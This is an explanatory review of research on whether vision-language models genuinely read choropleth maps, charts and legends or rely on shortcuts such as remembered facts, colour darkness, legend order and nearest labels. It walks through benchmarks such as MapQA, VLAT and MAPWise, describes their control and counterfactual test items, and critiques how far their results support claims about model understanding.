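# Do vision-language models understand the maps they read? Shortcuts on choropleth maps, charts and infographics

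## Thematic maps, the models that read them, and what counts as a shortcut

A thematic map shows how a quantity or category, such as rainfall, income or the winning party, varies from place to place. The most common kind is the choropleth map, which colours whole regions, such as states or counties, by their value. *Toward AI-Friendly Cartography* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the form to a map of literacy in France that Charles Dupin made in 1826. Today choropleth maps show election results, disease rates and census figures, often without a table of the underlying numbers.

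A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Users can give one a map and ask which county has the highest unemployment. It is easier to check the answer than to find out how the model reached it, because on an ordinary map the data agree with what people already know about the places, the depth of the colours, the order of the legend and the position of the printed numbers. A model that relies on any one of these may appear to have read the map.

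### A map of five regions

Our example is a map of population density, in people per square kilometre, for an invented country with five regions, A to E. The map's legend pairs each of four colours with a range of values, called a class. The colour scheme is sequential, meaning that the colours run from light to dark in the order of the values. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) also used four classes for their test maps in *Do Maps Still Matter for Machines*, as a common compromise between showing an order and keeping the colours easy to tell apart. Region B lies in the middle and borders A, C and D. Region E borders only D.

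| Region | Colour | Class in the legend | Borders B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | palest blue | under 50 | yes |
| B | light blue | 50–99 | – |
| C | dark blue | 200 and over | yes |
| D | mid blue | 100–199 | yes |
| E | light blue | 50–99 | no |

Which region bordering B has the highest value? The answer is C, and a full reading takes five steps:

1. Find the region, that is, the outline that goes with the name.
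2. See what colour fills it.
3. Match the colour to an entry in the legend.
4. Attach the value in that entry to the region, and to no other.
5. Relate the region to its neighbours: work out which regions touch B and which of them ranks highest.

Attaching the value to its region is an example of binding, which means matching a printed label or legend entry to the region, line or mark it belongs to. In *TerraArt*, Kawakatsu, Ly and Takasu (2026) argue that reading the digits correctly is not enough, and that a model understands a figure if it binds each printed number to the thing it labels and reasons from there. In *LegendBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a similar sequence of encoding, binding and inference, taken from older psychological work on how people read graphs. They point out that a legend is separate from the marks it explains, so the reader has to match the two across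 the image, and a mistake in matching them undermines every later step.

Relating B to its neighbours is spatial inference, which means reaching an answer from how places lie relative to each other, through adjacency, direction, clusters or trends. Wei and colleagues order their questions from naming the class of one region, through direction and adjacency, to comparing two regions, ranking regions, and recognising clusters and gradients. They call the question about B a local rank question. Some of their questions don't need spatial inference, because a model can find the highest value on the whole map, or say which of two named regions has the higher value, without using the regions' locations.

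### Four other ways to get C

If the country is real and C contains the capital, a model whose training text included that fact can answer C without the map.

C is also the darkest region on the map, so picking the darkest region gives the right answer too, without using the legend or B's borders. People use the same cue. Sun and colleagues review experiments in which readers expected darker colours to mean larger amounts. That expectation is correct on most published maps, because cartographers design sequential colour schemes to match it.

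A model can also use the order of the legend as a shortcut. If the legend lists "200 and over" at the top, the model can assume that the top entry is the highest class and look for that colour without reading the numbers. Zhang and colleagues warn of the equivalent on charts, where a model can use a name's position in the legend instead of reading the rank of its line from the plot.

Finally, some maps also print the values. If 240 is printed inside region C and 150 inside region D, a model can match each region name to the nearest number without checking which outline the number is in. Kawakatsu and colleagues note that when the nearest label is also the right one, a score cannot distinguish binding a value to its region from choosing the closest label.

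These routes skip very different amounts of work. A model that remembers the capital doesn't need the map at all, while one that takes the nearest number instead of reading each region's value still has to find B's neighbours and compare them. Both give the answer C, so the answer alone doesn't show which route the model took.

### How a model takes in an image

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a vision-language model into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that links them. The system cuts the image into small squares, called patches, and the encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a visual token. The system also splits the question into tokens, which are roughly words and pieces of words. In the typical design described in *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025), a connector converts the visual tokens into the same kind of number list as the text tokens,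 and the language model receives both in one sequence and writes its answer. The patch method comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which treats patches as a language model treats words. Its model adds a position code to each patch, but at the start of training the codes carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, and the model has to learn every spatial relation between patches from data. Anthropic's developer guide, *Vision*, gives a patch size of 28 by 28 pixels, so an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels becomes 1,296 visual tokens. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels for GPT-6 Astra.

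On a map, this means that a large region covers dozens of patches, while a legend swatch 20 pixels wide is smaller than one patch. The model can connect the two only through computation it has learned. Both companies caution users about this kind of task. OpenAI warns that its models may struggle with precise localisation and with graphs in which colours or line styles vary, and Anthropic describes the coordinates its models return as approximate. The language model has also learned many facts about the world from its training text, so it can answer from a remembered fact instead of from the map.

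### What counts as a shortcut

The term "shortcut" comes from machine learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped many known failures under the name shortcut learning and defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail when conditions change. One image classifier seemed to recognise cows until researchers tested it on cows away from grassland and found that it had relied heavily on the grass. Another model detected pneumonia in X-ray scans partly by identifying the hospital, for example from a metal token in the image, and taking into account how common pneumonia was there.

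Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it could have done so with at least three rules: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. Testing it on more pictures of that kind could not have shown which rule it used. When they broke the link between object and location, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned the location rule.

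This definition depends on the training data, since a shortcut works on data that resemble the training set and fails on other data. Outsiders rarely know which maps a commercial vision-language model was trained on, so a more practical definition for work on maps is that a shortcut is a cue that gives the right answer on usual items without the reading or reasoning the question is meant to test.

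Whether answering from memory counts as a shortcut depends partly on the purpose of the question. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". If someone only wants to know where most people live, the model can answer from memory, provided the memory is correct and the map shows nothing new. Memory is a shortcut when the question is a test of map reading, or when the user has a new map that may contradict what the model remembers.

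Geirhos and colleagues also adapt psychologist Lloyd Morgan's rule for studying animals, proposing that researchers should not credit a system with a higher ability if a shortcut would explain the result. They add that networks can still acquire such abilities. The rule therefore puts the burden of proof on those who claim a higher ability, but it doesn't establish what any particular model is doing. The concern remains relevant. *PragMatch* (2026), which tests models on mismatches between images and text, cites work by Chi and colleagues in which vision-language models answered questions about diagrams above chance level without seeing the diagrams. Chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing, such as 25% with four options.

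### Control items and conflict items

To find out whether a model used a shortcut, an experimenter has to test it where the shortcut gives a wrong answer. The usual method is to build two items on the same question that otherwise differ as little as possible, a control item in which the shortcut leads to the right answer and a conflict item in which it leads to a wrong one. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the same idea for photographs, such as an image that combines the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant.

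The map of five regions is a control item for all four cues. One change for each turns it into a conflict item:

| Cue | Change to the map | Answer from the cue | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered fact | C and D exchange values | C | D |
| Darkest region | Dark now stands for low values, on the map and in the legend | A | C |
| Legend order | The legend lists the lowest class at the top | A | C |
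| Nearest number | 240 and 150 stand outside their regions, and the thin lines joining them to C and D cross | D | C |

A counterfactual map is one whose names, values or colours an experimenter has deliberately changed so that it no longer matches the real world or the usual convention.

Testing for a single cue may take more than one conflict item. Suppose the colours keep their usual order but E now has a density of 240, C has 150 and D has 80. The darkest region is E, which does not border B, so the right answer is still C. A model that picks the darkest of B's neighbours gets this item right but gets the item with the reversed colour scheme wrong. Either item alone would be misleading, because the model uses the borders but ignores the legend.

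Scores on conflict items also help distinguish shortcuts from confusion. A model that guesses among B's three neighbours is right a third of the time on both control and conflict items. A model that always follows the cue is right on every control item and wrong on every conflict item. Accuracy well below chance on conflict items therefore suggests that the model is following the cue, though estimating how often takes a further calculation. A smaller drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because crossing lines or a reversed colour scheme might make a map harder for any reader. Experimenters need people to answer the same items to rule that out.

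### MapQA and the start of map question answering

*MapQA* (Chang, Palzer and colleagues, 2022) was the first large collection of questions about choropleth maps. It contains 795,525 questions, generated from templates, on 62,367 maps of the United States. One template generates questions about whether a given state has the highest value among the states that border another state, which is almost the question about B.

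The collection has three equal parts. The first consists of published health-policy maps, all in the same style. The second redraws the same data in many styles, with separate colour scales for training and testing, so that a model cannot learn one scale and ignore the legend. The third uses the varied styles but fills the states with artificial data. Shortcuts were evident in the results of a model that saw the questions but not the maps. It scored 80.4% on questions about the appearance of the uniform maps, and 57.6% when the styles varied.

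The artificial data exposed a subtler shortcut. Chang and colleagues concluded that earlier question-answering models had exploited regularities in real statistics. New York, with its larger population, is likely to have more COVID-19 cases than Montana, whatever the colours on the map. They scored answers by how much the model's list overlapped with the correct list, and supplied the text of the legends so that misread print would not matter. One earlier model fell from 72.4% on the redrawn real data to 49.1% on the artificial data, and another fell from 81.3% to 72.2%. Four students who answered a sample of the questions fell only from 92.4% to 89.8%. Chang and colleagues' own system, which first extracted a table of values from the map and then answered from the table, lost less than three points.

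The comparison is between two collections of maps, not two versions of the same map, so it cannot show which individual answers came from the regularities. The models learned these regularities from MapQA's training maps. General-purpose vision-language models already have such knowledge before they see any test maps, and in 2023 researchers began testing one of them, OpenAI's GPT-4V, on maps and charts.

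## GPT-4V's first tests on maps and charts

On 6 November 2023, OpenAI gave developers access to GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that takes images as well as text. Less than two months later, Xu and Tao submitted the first draft of *Map Reading and Analysis with GPT-4V(ision)* (2024) to a journal.

Xu and Tao began with a textbook map of spotted owl habitat in Oregon, shaded from "None" to "Good". GPT-4V listed every element, including the title, the legend and the scale bars in miles and kilometres, and explained how the legend worked. Google's Gemini Pro Vision gave a shorter but correct answer, while OpenGVLab's Sphinx misinterpreted the map. Since published maps might have been in the models' training data, Xu and Tao also drew 100 new ones from 2019 US census figures on population, unemployment and income. Some were choropleth maps, and others showed values by symbol size or dot density.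 With the titles removed, GPT-4V named the right type for 98 maps, Gemini Pro Vision for 70 and Sphinx for one.

Because the maps were new, the model could not have recognised them as familiar pictures. But a model can tell a dot map from a choropleth map without reading any values. It could also have answered questions about values from memory, because the maps showed real census figures.

Xu and Tao tested only GPT-4V on the harder tasks, which they call map analysis, usually with one map or one set of maps. GPT-4V had mixed results on spatial patterns. On a figure with three groups of points, it recognised the random and evenly dispersed groups only after a second prompt explained that the coloured circles around the groups marked different patterns. On a map of Chicago with burglaries and thefts plotted over income, it suggested that theft was more closely related to income. This matched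 the correlations Xu and Tao calculated, but a guess between the two crimes would be right half the time.

GPT-4V had clearer trouble with values. It described changes in rainfall between 2000 and 2020 only qualitatively. It could not measure the scales of two maps precisely, and it reversed the relative positions of Hollywood and North Miami Beach in Florida. Xu and Tao also list difficulty with graphs and text in varying colours or line styles.

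Some of the strengths Xu and Tao report could equally be signs of a shortcut. Given satellite images of Houston's lights before and during a winter storm, GPT-4V described a loss of light near Cypress, which isn't labeled on the images. Xu and Tao count this as useful geographic knowledge, but the same knowledge could produce an answer that the images don't support. They also credit GPT-4V with linking darker shades to higher incomes on a crowded map. A model that ignored the legend and always treated darker shades as higher values would have given the same answer.

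In the journal's published reviews of the first draft, one reviewer wrote that the evaluation in particular "needs to be significantly improved" and asked for a baseline or other models to compare with. Another objected that each case used a single map, mostly from existing materials, and asked how often GPT-4V was right on a specific type of question. The final article includes the two other models and the 100 new maps. The analysis tasks still rest on a few examples that Xu and Tao judged themselves, which they acknowledge could introduce bias. None of those tasks had a second version in which a shortcut would give the wrong answer.

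### GPT-4V takes a test made for people

Bendeck and Stasko (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the GPT-4 Multimodal Language Model*, used a test that already had human scores. The Visualization Literacy Assessment Test, or VLAT, dates from 2017 and measures how well the general public reads charts. It has 53 multiple-choice questions on 12 kinds of chart, one of them a choropleth map. The tasks include retrieving a value, finding the highest or lowest value and identifying a trend. Test-takers can choose "Omit" instead of guessing, and the scoring removes the benefit of guessing:

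corrected score = R − W / (C − 1)

Here R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of options. On questions with four options, a guesser gets one right for every three wrong, so the corrected score is 1 − 3/3 = 0. The people in the original study averaged a corrected score of 28.82.

Bendeck and Stasko tested GPT-4V in January and February 2024. They told it to answer from the chart, not external knowledge, asked each question three times, and counted an answer as right only if it was right every time. GPT-4V scored 19.67, which puts it at about the 16th percentile of people. It correctly answered 4 of 5 questions about trends and 8 of 12 about highest or lowest values, but only 3 of 13 questions that required reading a specific value. In an example from their slides, GPT-4V read Japan's average internet speed as 14 megabits per second instead of 15, but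 correctly counted seven countries with slower internet than Thailand on the same chart.

GPT-4V answered one of three questions correctly on the choropleth map of unemployment by US state. The tasks were to read one state's rate, find the state with the highest rate, and compare two named states. None depends on where the states lie relative to each other, so even a perfect score would not have been evidence of spatial inference.

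Bendeck and Stasko also gave GPT-4V 629 questions about bar and line charts. It answered 31% correctly from the chart alone and 87% when they added the underlying data, so most of its errors came from misreading the chart. Colour remained a problem even with the data, which did not show which colour represented each category. In all three runs, GPT-4V misread fairly unambiguous colour legends. On the VLAT, eight of the nine questions it omitted were about charts that use several colours.

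The VLAT's charts show real data, so the test cannot reveal whether a model took the shortcut of answering from memory. The 629 chart questions measure how much GPT-4V depends on having the numbers, but none includes a cue that conflicts with the right answer. Bendeck and Stasko included such cues in their third set of tasks, which used designs known to mislead people. They drew each chart twice with the same data, once normally and once deceptively.

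One pair showed an area chart with a normal vertical axis and then with an inverted one, which made a rising quantity seem to fall. GPT-4V consistently answered that the quantity was increasing on the normal chart and decreasing on the inverted one. It took a shortcut that people also take, following the shape and ignoring the numbers on the axis, although it had correctly answered all 18 earlier questions about axes and titles.

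Another pair consisted of choropleth maps of Africa that showed the same data. Darker colours meant higher values on the first map and lower values on the second. Northern Africa had high values, so a model that assumed darker meant higher would have called it low on the second map. GPT-4V called it high in two runs out of three and was uncertain in the other. It probably didn't get "high" from the legend, because its other answers badly misread the colours. When Bendeck and Stasko asked about misleading design, it described the second map as having "darker shades indicating higher support", and when they showed it the two maps side by side, it judged each country's colour to be the same on both. It might have known something about the region, but this pair couldn't test that, because the data didn't change.

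### Four models on the same tests

*Benchmarking Visual Language Models on Standardized Visualization Literacy Tests* (Pandey and Ottley, 2025) tested four newer models on the original VLAT, ten times each, with the questions and options in random order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 67.9% right, slightly above the human average of 65.5%. GPT-4o got 49.8%, Llama 3.2 Vision 43.8% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 42.5%.

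The models scored between 26.7% and 53.3% on the map questions. They did better on treemaps, which show a hierarchy as nested rectangles, and Pandey and Ottley suggest that the models handle hierarchies better than geographic relationships. But the VLAT's map questions don't involve geographic relationships, so the scores can't show how well the models handle them. A low score on the map questions could come from small regions, similar shades or a misread legend.

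They also used CALVI, a test of 45 questions about misleading charts. Claude, the best of the four models on the VLAT, was the worst on CALVI with 21.8%, and Gemini was the best with 30.0%. People averaged 39% in the original study, though each saw only 15 of the 45 questions. When a scale ran in an unconventional direction, people were right about half the time and the models were right 8% to 18% of the time. Unlike the VLAT, CALVI can reveal reliance on visual conventions, because following the convention leads to a wrong answer. But the accuracy figures alone don't show whether the models' wrong answers were the ones that the misleading design invites.

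### Why a good score does not prove that the model used the image

Claude's VLAT score matched the general public's, but a model may have memorized the real figures behind the charts, such as oil prices and unemployment rates. The test's questions and answers may also be in the training data, because the test has been available since 2017. The wording of a question or its options can also reveal the answer.

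These routes are common in tests of vision-language models. In *MMGist* (2026), models received only the text of questions from well-known image benchmarks. They answered 66.7% correctly on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge.

Researchers need conflict items to test whether a model ignores an image it is given. Guan, Liu and colleagues made such items from charts, tables and maps for *HallusionBench* in October 2023. They found that when GPT-4V could answer a question without an image, it tended to rely on its own knowledge even when given one. *Towards Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Refining Textual Embeddings* (2025) describes one of their edited maps, on which New York State borders Lake Huron. The model Video-LLaVA answered according to real geography. This is a conflict item for memory, but it asks only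 a yes-or-no question and the map requires no legend.

### VLAT charts with changed data

Hong, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?*, applied the same idea to the VLAT. They redrew all 12 charts with random values, adjusted some to keep trends in the data, and made every correct answer different from the original. They then asked GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision each of the 53 questions 120 times, varying the order of the options. GPT-4V did better than the public on only 14 questions and better than guessing on 25. Gemini did better than the public on 15 and better than guessing on 24.

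The choropleth map again showed state unemployment in 2015, now with invented rates. The public's scores come from the original map.

| Question | Public | GPT-4V | Gemini | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was Indiana's rate? | 24% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Which state had the highest rate? | 97% | 93% | 72% | 25% |
| Was Arizona's rate higher than Oklahoma's? | 92% | 80% | 0% | 50% |

Both models scored far below chance on Indiana's rate, a sign that they were following a false cue. Hong and colleagues repeated the question without answer options, both with and without the map. The right answer was between 1.1% and 2.3%. In 480 attempts, Gemini answered correctly once and GPT-4V never did. Both gave figures close to Indiana's real rate, which is good evidence that they answered from memory.

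GPT-4V must have used the map to score 93% on the highest state, because recalling the real-world answer from memory would have been wrong. It may not have used the legend, since on a conventional colour scheme it could have picked the darkest state. Gemini's 0% on Arizona and Oklahoma is harder to interpret, because it could have come from relying on memory of the real rates or from always answering "true" or always answering "false".

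Hong and colleagues conclude more generally that the models relied heavily on existing knowledge, partly because the models did no better with the chart than without it for most combinations of chart and task. That comparison is weaker evidence than the answers about Indiana, because a model that can't read a chart will guess in both cases and get the same score. They also used different versions of the models for the questions without images.

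In another experiment, Hong and colleagues replaced the names on nine of the charts with labels such as "Country N" and "Party A", without changing the data. GPT-4V's average rose from 30.9% to 42.0%, and Gemini's from 39.0% to 43.1%. The largest change was on a chart of party approval ratings, where GPT-4V rose from 4.2% to 36.8%. Guessing would score about 33% on that chart's three questions, so removing the party names seems to have stopped GPT-4V from being misled by them, but not enabled it to read the chart. The experiment left out the choropleth map because its geography would still be recognisable without names. Later researchers instead printed invented or shuffled names on maps, including in MAPWise, a set of map questions they used to test GPT-4o.

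Bendeck and Stasko had run a similar check and come to the opposite conclusion. They made 12 charts and 53 questions of their own with artificial data. GPT-4V performed much as it had on the real VLAT, and they saw "little evidence" that it had benefited from prior knowledge. Their prompt, unlike Hong and colleagues', told GPT-4V to use only the chart, but Bendeck and Stasko report that this instruction made no major difference. The design of the data may matter more. Hong and colleagues deliberately made the right answers differ from the original ones, whereas with artificial data a model may have no relevant knowledge to help or mislead it.

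### Newer models and the two kinds of score

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* that accuracy can mislead on the changed VLAT as well as on the original. A model may answer the changed version wrongly because it misread the chart, or because it read the chart correctly but preferred the fact it remembered. Only a right answer on the changed version is fairly clear evidence that the model used the chart.

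They gave both versions to 15 models, with any adjustable reasoning set to its lowest level. GPT-5.5 fell from 80.1% on the original to 66.2% on the changed version, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 99.7% to 93.3%. When prompted to describe the chart and extract its values before answering, GPT-5.5 scored 93.9% on the original and 88.0% on the changed version, which narrowed the gap from 14 points to 6. One smaller model, Gemma-4-26B, did better on the changed version. Because the two versions differ in their charts as well as in whether they agree with the facts, a gap of a few points may only reflect harder charts.

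Lee and colleagues built a third version of the VLAT, in which the charts contradict well-known facts, to tell whether a wrong answer came from misreading the chart or from relying on prior knowledge. Each question has one option that matches the chart and another that matches the real world. They also tested each model on the same charts without identifying names, to measure how well it could read them, and on the questions without charts, to measure what it already knew. If a model reads the anonymous chart correctly but chooses the real-world answer when the names are restored, poor chart reading is unlikely to be the cause.

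The newer models do read many charts, since memorised answers cannot account for their high scores on changed data. Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, drew another set of VLAT charts so that the models could not have seen them. Claude Opus 4.5 got 79.9% right, GPT-5.2 Pro 91.1% and Gemini 3 Flash 93.7%. The choropleth map was one of the harder charts. GPT-5.2 Pro did worse than GPT-4V had in Hong and colleagues' test on only three question types, and one of these was comparing two states on the choropleth map.

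## Maps with invented or shuffled place names

Even on a map without names, a model may recognise the states by their outlines. It may recall where places are as well as facts about them, such as a state's unemployment rate, and use the locations to find Indiana or work out which states border Canada. Recalling locations is less clearly a shortcut than recalling facts, because people also do it when they read a map without labels.

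In *MAPWise*, Mukhopadhyay, Rajgaria and colleagues (2025; first version 2024) changed names and values on maps to see how far models depended on prior knowledge of the places. The dataset has about 1,000 questions for each of three countries, the United States, India and China, based on choropleth maps of real health, economic and population figures. Experts wrote the questions by hand from 43 templates. Some legends divide the values into classes, and others are continuous colour bars.

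Some questions require geographic knowledge even on an ordinary map. Examples include "How many states bordering Canada have a value lower than New Mexico?" and a question that depends on knowing which Chinese provinces lie on the East China Sea. A high score on the ordinary maps would therefore reflect both map reading and prior knowledge of geography.

The models' scores were not high. Three people answered a sample of 450 questions, 150 per country, and the majority answer counted. These are the results for India, in percent, on maps with printed state names:

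| Type of answer | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 97.0 | 71.5 | 56.4 |
| One name | 86.2 | 40.1 | 38.5 |
| A count | 80.0 | 35.5 | 24.5 |
| A range of values | 89.3 | 55.8 | 40.3 |
| A list of states (precision) | 98.6 | 49.9 | 34.6 |

Precision is the share of the states the model listed that are correct. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also report recall, the share of the correct states that the model listed.

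### Maps without labels and maps without colours

Removing the printed state names made little difference. On the Indian maps, GPT-4o's yes/no accuracy fell from 71.5% to 66.5% and its accuracy on ranges fell from 55.8% to 53.5%. Gemini's yes/no accuracy rose from 56.4% to 59.0%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues conclude that labels can help but are "not a critical factor".

There are several possible reasons. The models may recognise the states by their outlines and positions, as a person would. They may be so bad at matching values to regions that labels don't help. Or they may answer from remembered statistics and need neither the labels nor the map.

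Hatched maps make remembered statistics unlikely as a general explanation. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues redrew maps with black-and-white patterns, called hatching, in place of colours. A model that remembers the statistics should do as well on a hatched map as on a coloured one, however hard the patterns are to tell apart. On US maps with separate classes, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 74.8% with colours to 26.7% with hatching on ranges, and from 73.7% to 49.8% on yes/no questions. Gemini's fell from 70.5% to 54.0% on ranges and from 66.2% to 49.4% on yes/no questions, though it did slightly better with hatching on questions that ask for one name. Both models must have been getting much of their information from the colours. They could still have been using a shortcut, such as assuming that darker means higher, because the hatching removed that cue too.

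### Three ways to change a map

For the main test of memory, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues took 240 of the US questions, covering 90 maps and 26 templates, and made three altered versions:

- **Invented names.** GPT-4 made up a name for every state, so that Alabama became Aquilis and Arkansas became Davina. The maps showed the first two letters of each invented name, and the prompt included a dictionary of the names.
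- **Shuffled names.** The states exchanged names, so that Alabama became Montana, while each region kept its value.
- **Moved values.** The states kept their names but exchanged values, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues worked out the answers again where necessary.

*MAPWise* states explicitly that the names were moved in its shuffled maps, and it shows an example. Its data repository describes these maps as having "shuffled region-value assignments", which sounds more like the values were moved.

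The versions interfere with memory in different ways:

| Version | Remembered facts about a state | Remembered outlines and locations |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names | Still true, once translated with the dictionary | Still useful, once translated |
| Shuffled names | Usually false for the state with that printed name | Lead to the wrong name |
| Moved values | Usually false | Still useful |

A model can therefore still use remembered facts to answer correctly when the place names are invented. If it remembers that Alabama has a high value, it can look up Alabama in the dictionary and answer "Aquilis". Moving the values is a better way to test whether models recall the data. Shuffling the names tests whether a model uses the printed label or the name it associates with the outline.

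### What Gemini and the open models did

Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, had these scores, in percent, when the prompt asked it to think step by step:

| Version | Yes or no | One name | Count | Range | List precision | List recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.2 | 35.4 | 20.0 | 35.4 | 47.5 | 60.2 |
| Invented names | 53.1 | 24.0 | 11.1 | 35.4 | 24.9 | 38.3 |
| Shuffled names | 63.3 | 25.0 | 22.2 | 37.5 | 18.8 | 25.7 |
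| Moved values | 53.1 | 30.2 | 31.1 | 40.6 | 39.9 | 45.4 |

The yes/no scores provide very little evidence. They correspond to 29, 26 and 31 right answers out of 49 on the original, invented-name and shuffled-name maps. Guessing would give 24.5 right answers on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so all three results are within two standard deviations of guessing. The apparent improvement from the original to the shuffled-name maps is only two questions.

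The lists changed much more. Precision fell by about half with invented names and further with shuffled names. Two open models, Idefics2 and InternLM-XComposer2, almost stopped giving correct names. On questions that ask for one name, they fell from 31.3% and 13.5%, respectively, to zero with invented names. Their list precision, about 26% for both on the original maps, fell to zero and 4.0%, respectively.

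A model that keeps writing "Alabama" when the answer is "Aquilis" will score zero even if it has found the correct region and read its colour, so this collapse doesn't prove that the open models had been relying on memory. In the responses, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that the open models would begin to reason about the question and then almost always make up the names. With shuffled names, the same two models scored between 7.8% and 12.5% on these measures. That isn't necessarily better reading, because a wrong answer that uses real state names will sometimes match by luck.

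### Memory or a harder answer?

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say that the models often relied on internal knowledge or produced hallucinated names, despite instructions not to. In their conference slides, *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Advanced Map Queries* (2025), they answer "Sometimes" to the question of whether models really see the map. But the invented names also made the task harder for reasons unrelated to memory, because the model had to read the map, find each state in a long dictionary and copy out an unfamiliar name, several times when the answer was a list.

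The results for ranges support this explanation. An answer such as "100–199" contains no state name, and Gemini scored 35.4% on ranges with both the original and the invented names. If the altered map had stopped Gemini from reading colours and legends, this score should have fallen too. Gemini lost accuracy mostly on answers that contain names. The number of correct answers to count questions also fell, but only from nine to five.

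A second prompt told the models to identify the relevant regions, list the states in them, read each state's value from the legend, and only then answer. With this prompt, Gemini's score on questions that ask for one name rose from 39.6% to 43.8% when the names were invented, so it was able to use the dictionary, at least for a single name. Its list precision still fell from 43.3% to 24.9%, almost exactly the same level as with the simpler prompt. Translation errors that accumulate over a long list could explain this drop, though memory could also have interfered.

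Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) make the general version of this objection in *Compared to What?*. Every counterfactual edit changes incidental wording as well as the thing researchers want to test, so they need to know how much a model's answers vary after edits that preserve the meaning. For MAPWise, a suitable baseline would be an unaltered map with the real names, and an instruction to answer in invented names from the dictionary. If list precision fell there too, the cause would be translating the names, since the map is unaltered. A human score on the altered maps would also help, but the human baseline covers only the ordinary maps.

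Shuffled names are better evidence of interference from memory than invented ones, because the model doesn't have to write unfamiliar words. Gemini's list precision fell to 18.8% with the simpler prompt and 6.8% with the more detailed one. If five of the 50 states belong in the answer, a random list of states would average 10% precision, so Gemini's lists were often not much better than random ones, and perhaps no better.

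Gemini could have relied on memory in two ways. Suppose the region that is really Montana has the highest value and the map labels it "Ohio", so the right answer is "Ohio". Gemini might read the region's colour correctly but recognise its outline and answer "Montana", which would be a failure to bind the printed label to its region. It might also ignore the colours and list the states it has memorised as having high values, which would be a failure to read the data at all. Scoring the lists again, against the states' real names, would help to distinguish these failures. If Gemini had found the right regions and named them from memory, its precision on this second score would return to about the original level.

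The yes/no results with the detailed prompt suggest that Gemini got some information from the shuffled maps. It was right 35 times out of 49 (71.4%), which is three standard deviations above the 50% expected from guessing. This is only suggestive, because a model that tends to answer "no" can also beat 50% if most of the right answers are "no".

### Moving the values

The version with moved values avoids the problem of translation and directly contradicts remembered facts. Gemini's scores did not collapse, as they should have if it had mostly been recalling real statistics. With the simpler prompt, list precision fell from 47.5% to 39.9% and recall from 60.2% to 45.4%, but scores on counts and ranges rose. The drop in list scores could come from memory in some cases, but it could also come from the map itself. In real data, neighbouring states often have similar values, and exchanging values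 at random breaks up these groups and scatters the states that belong in a list.

Hong and colleagues' result for Indiana's unemployment rate suggested the opposite, but the two findings are compatible. Their question came from a published test with a well-known dataset and asked for one specific number. The maps in MAPWise show many less familiar statistics, such as weekly vaccine allocations, for which a model may have no Indiana figure to recall.

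Idefics2's yes/no accuracy fell from 55.1% to 32.7% when the values moved. Accuracy below chance can mean that a model is following a false cue, but it can also result from unusable responses, which Mukhopadhyay and colleagues counted as wrong. They attribute the low yes/no scores of two other open models, CogAgent and QwenVL, mainly to such responses. QwenVL failed to give a valid answer to 97 yes/no questions. Moving the values may also have changed how many of the right answers were "yes", which would lower the accuracy of a model that usually answers yes.

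### The published figures for GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the strongest model on most of the ordinary MAPWise questions, so its results on the altered maps would be the most interesting, but the published figures are not usable. In 22 of the 24 cells for the simpler prompt, GPT-4o's score is 1.94 to 2.11 points above Gemini's. In the other two, it is 1.57 and 3.04 points above. On the ordinary maps, the two models differ far more, and in both directions. On hatched US maps, for example, GPT-4o scored 16.1% on questions that ask for one name, while Gemini scored 56.2%.

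The count questions show that the figures can't all be ordinary scores. A count is either right or wrong, and every other model's count accuracy is a multiple of 1/45, which implies 45 questions. GPT-4o's are not:

| Version | Gemini's accuracy | Right answers out of 45 | GPT-4o's accuracy | Right answers out of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.00% | 9 | 22.11% | 9.95 |
| Invented names | 11.11% | 5 | 13.13% | 5.91 |
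| Shuffled names | 22.22% | 10 | 24.24% | 10.91 |
| Moved values | 31.11% | 14 | 33.13% | 14.91 |

Ten right answers out of 45 would be 22.22%, and six would be 13.33%. Rounding cannot produce 22.11% or 13.13%.

GPT-4o's figures for the detailed prompt have similar problems. They are within 3.4 points of Gemini's in all 24 cells, and the count accuracy with shuffled names is 12.22%, which is 5.5 questions out of 45 and not a whole number.

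The figures for the simpler prompt have not changed since the 2024 version. No correction appears in the official conference record for *MAPWise* (Mukhopadhyay and colleagues), on its project page, in its data repository or in the slides. The cause may be a simple mistake in preparing the table. Until someone reruns the test or publishes the individual answers, *MAPWise* provides no evidence about how GPT-4o handles altered names or values.

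### MapIQ and knowledge of the topic

*MapIQ* (Srivastava, Lei and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of maps. It shows each of 258 sets of US statistics in three ways: as a choropleth map, as a cartogram in which every state is a hexagon of the same size, and as a map with circles of different sizes. Each map has 19 questions, for a total of 14,706. The tasks range from finding one state's class to identifying clusters and comparing whole regions.

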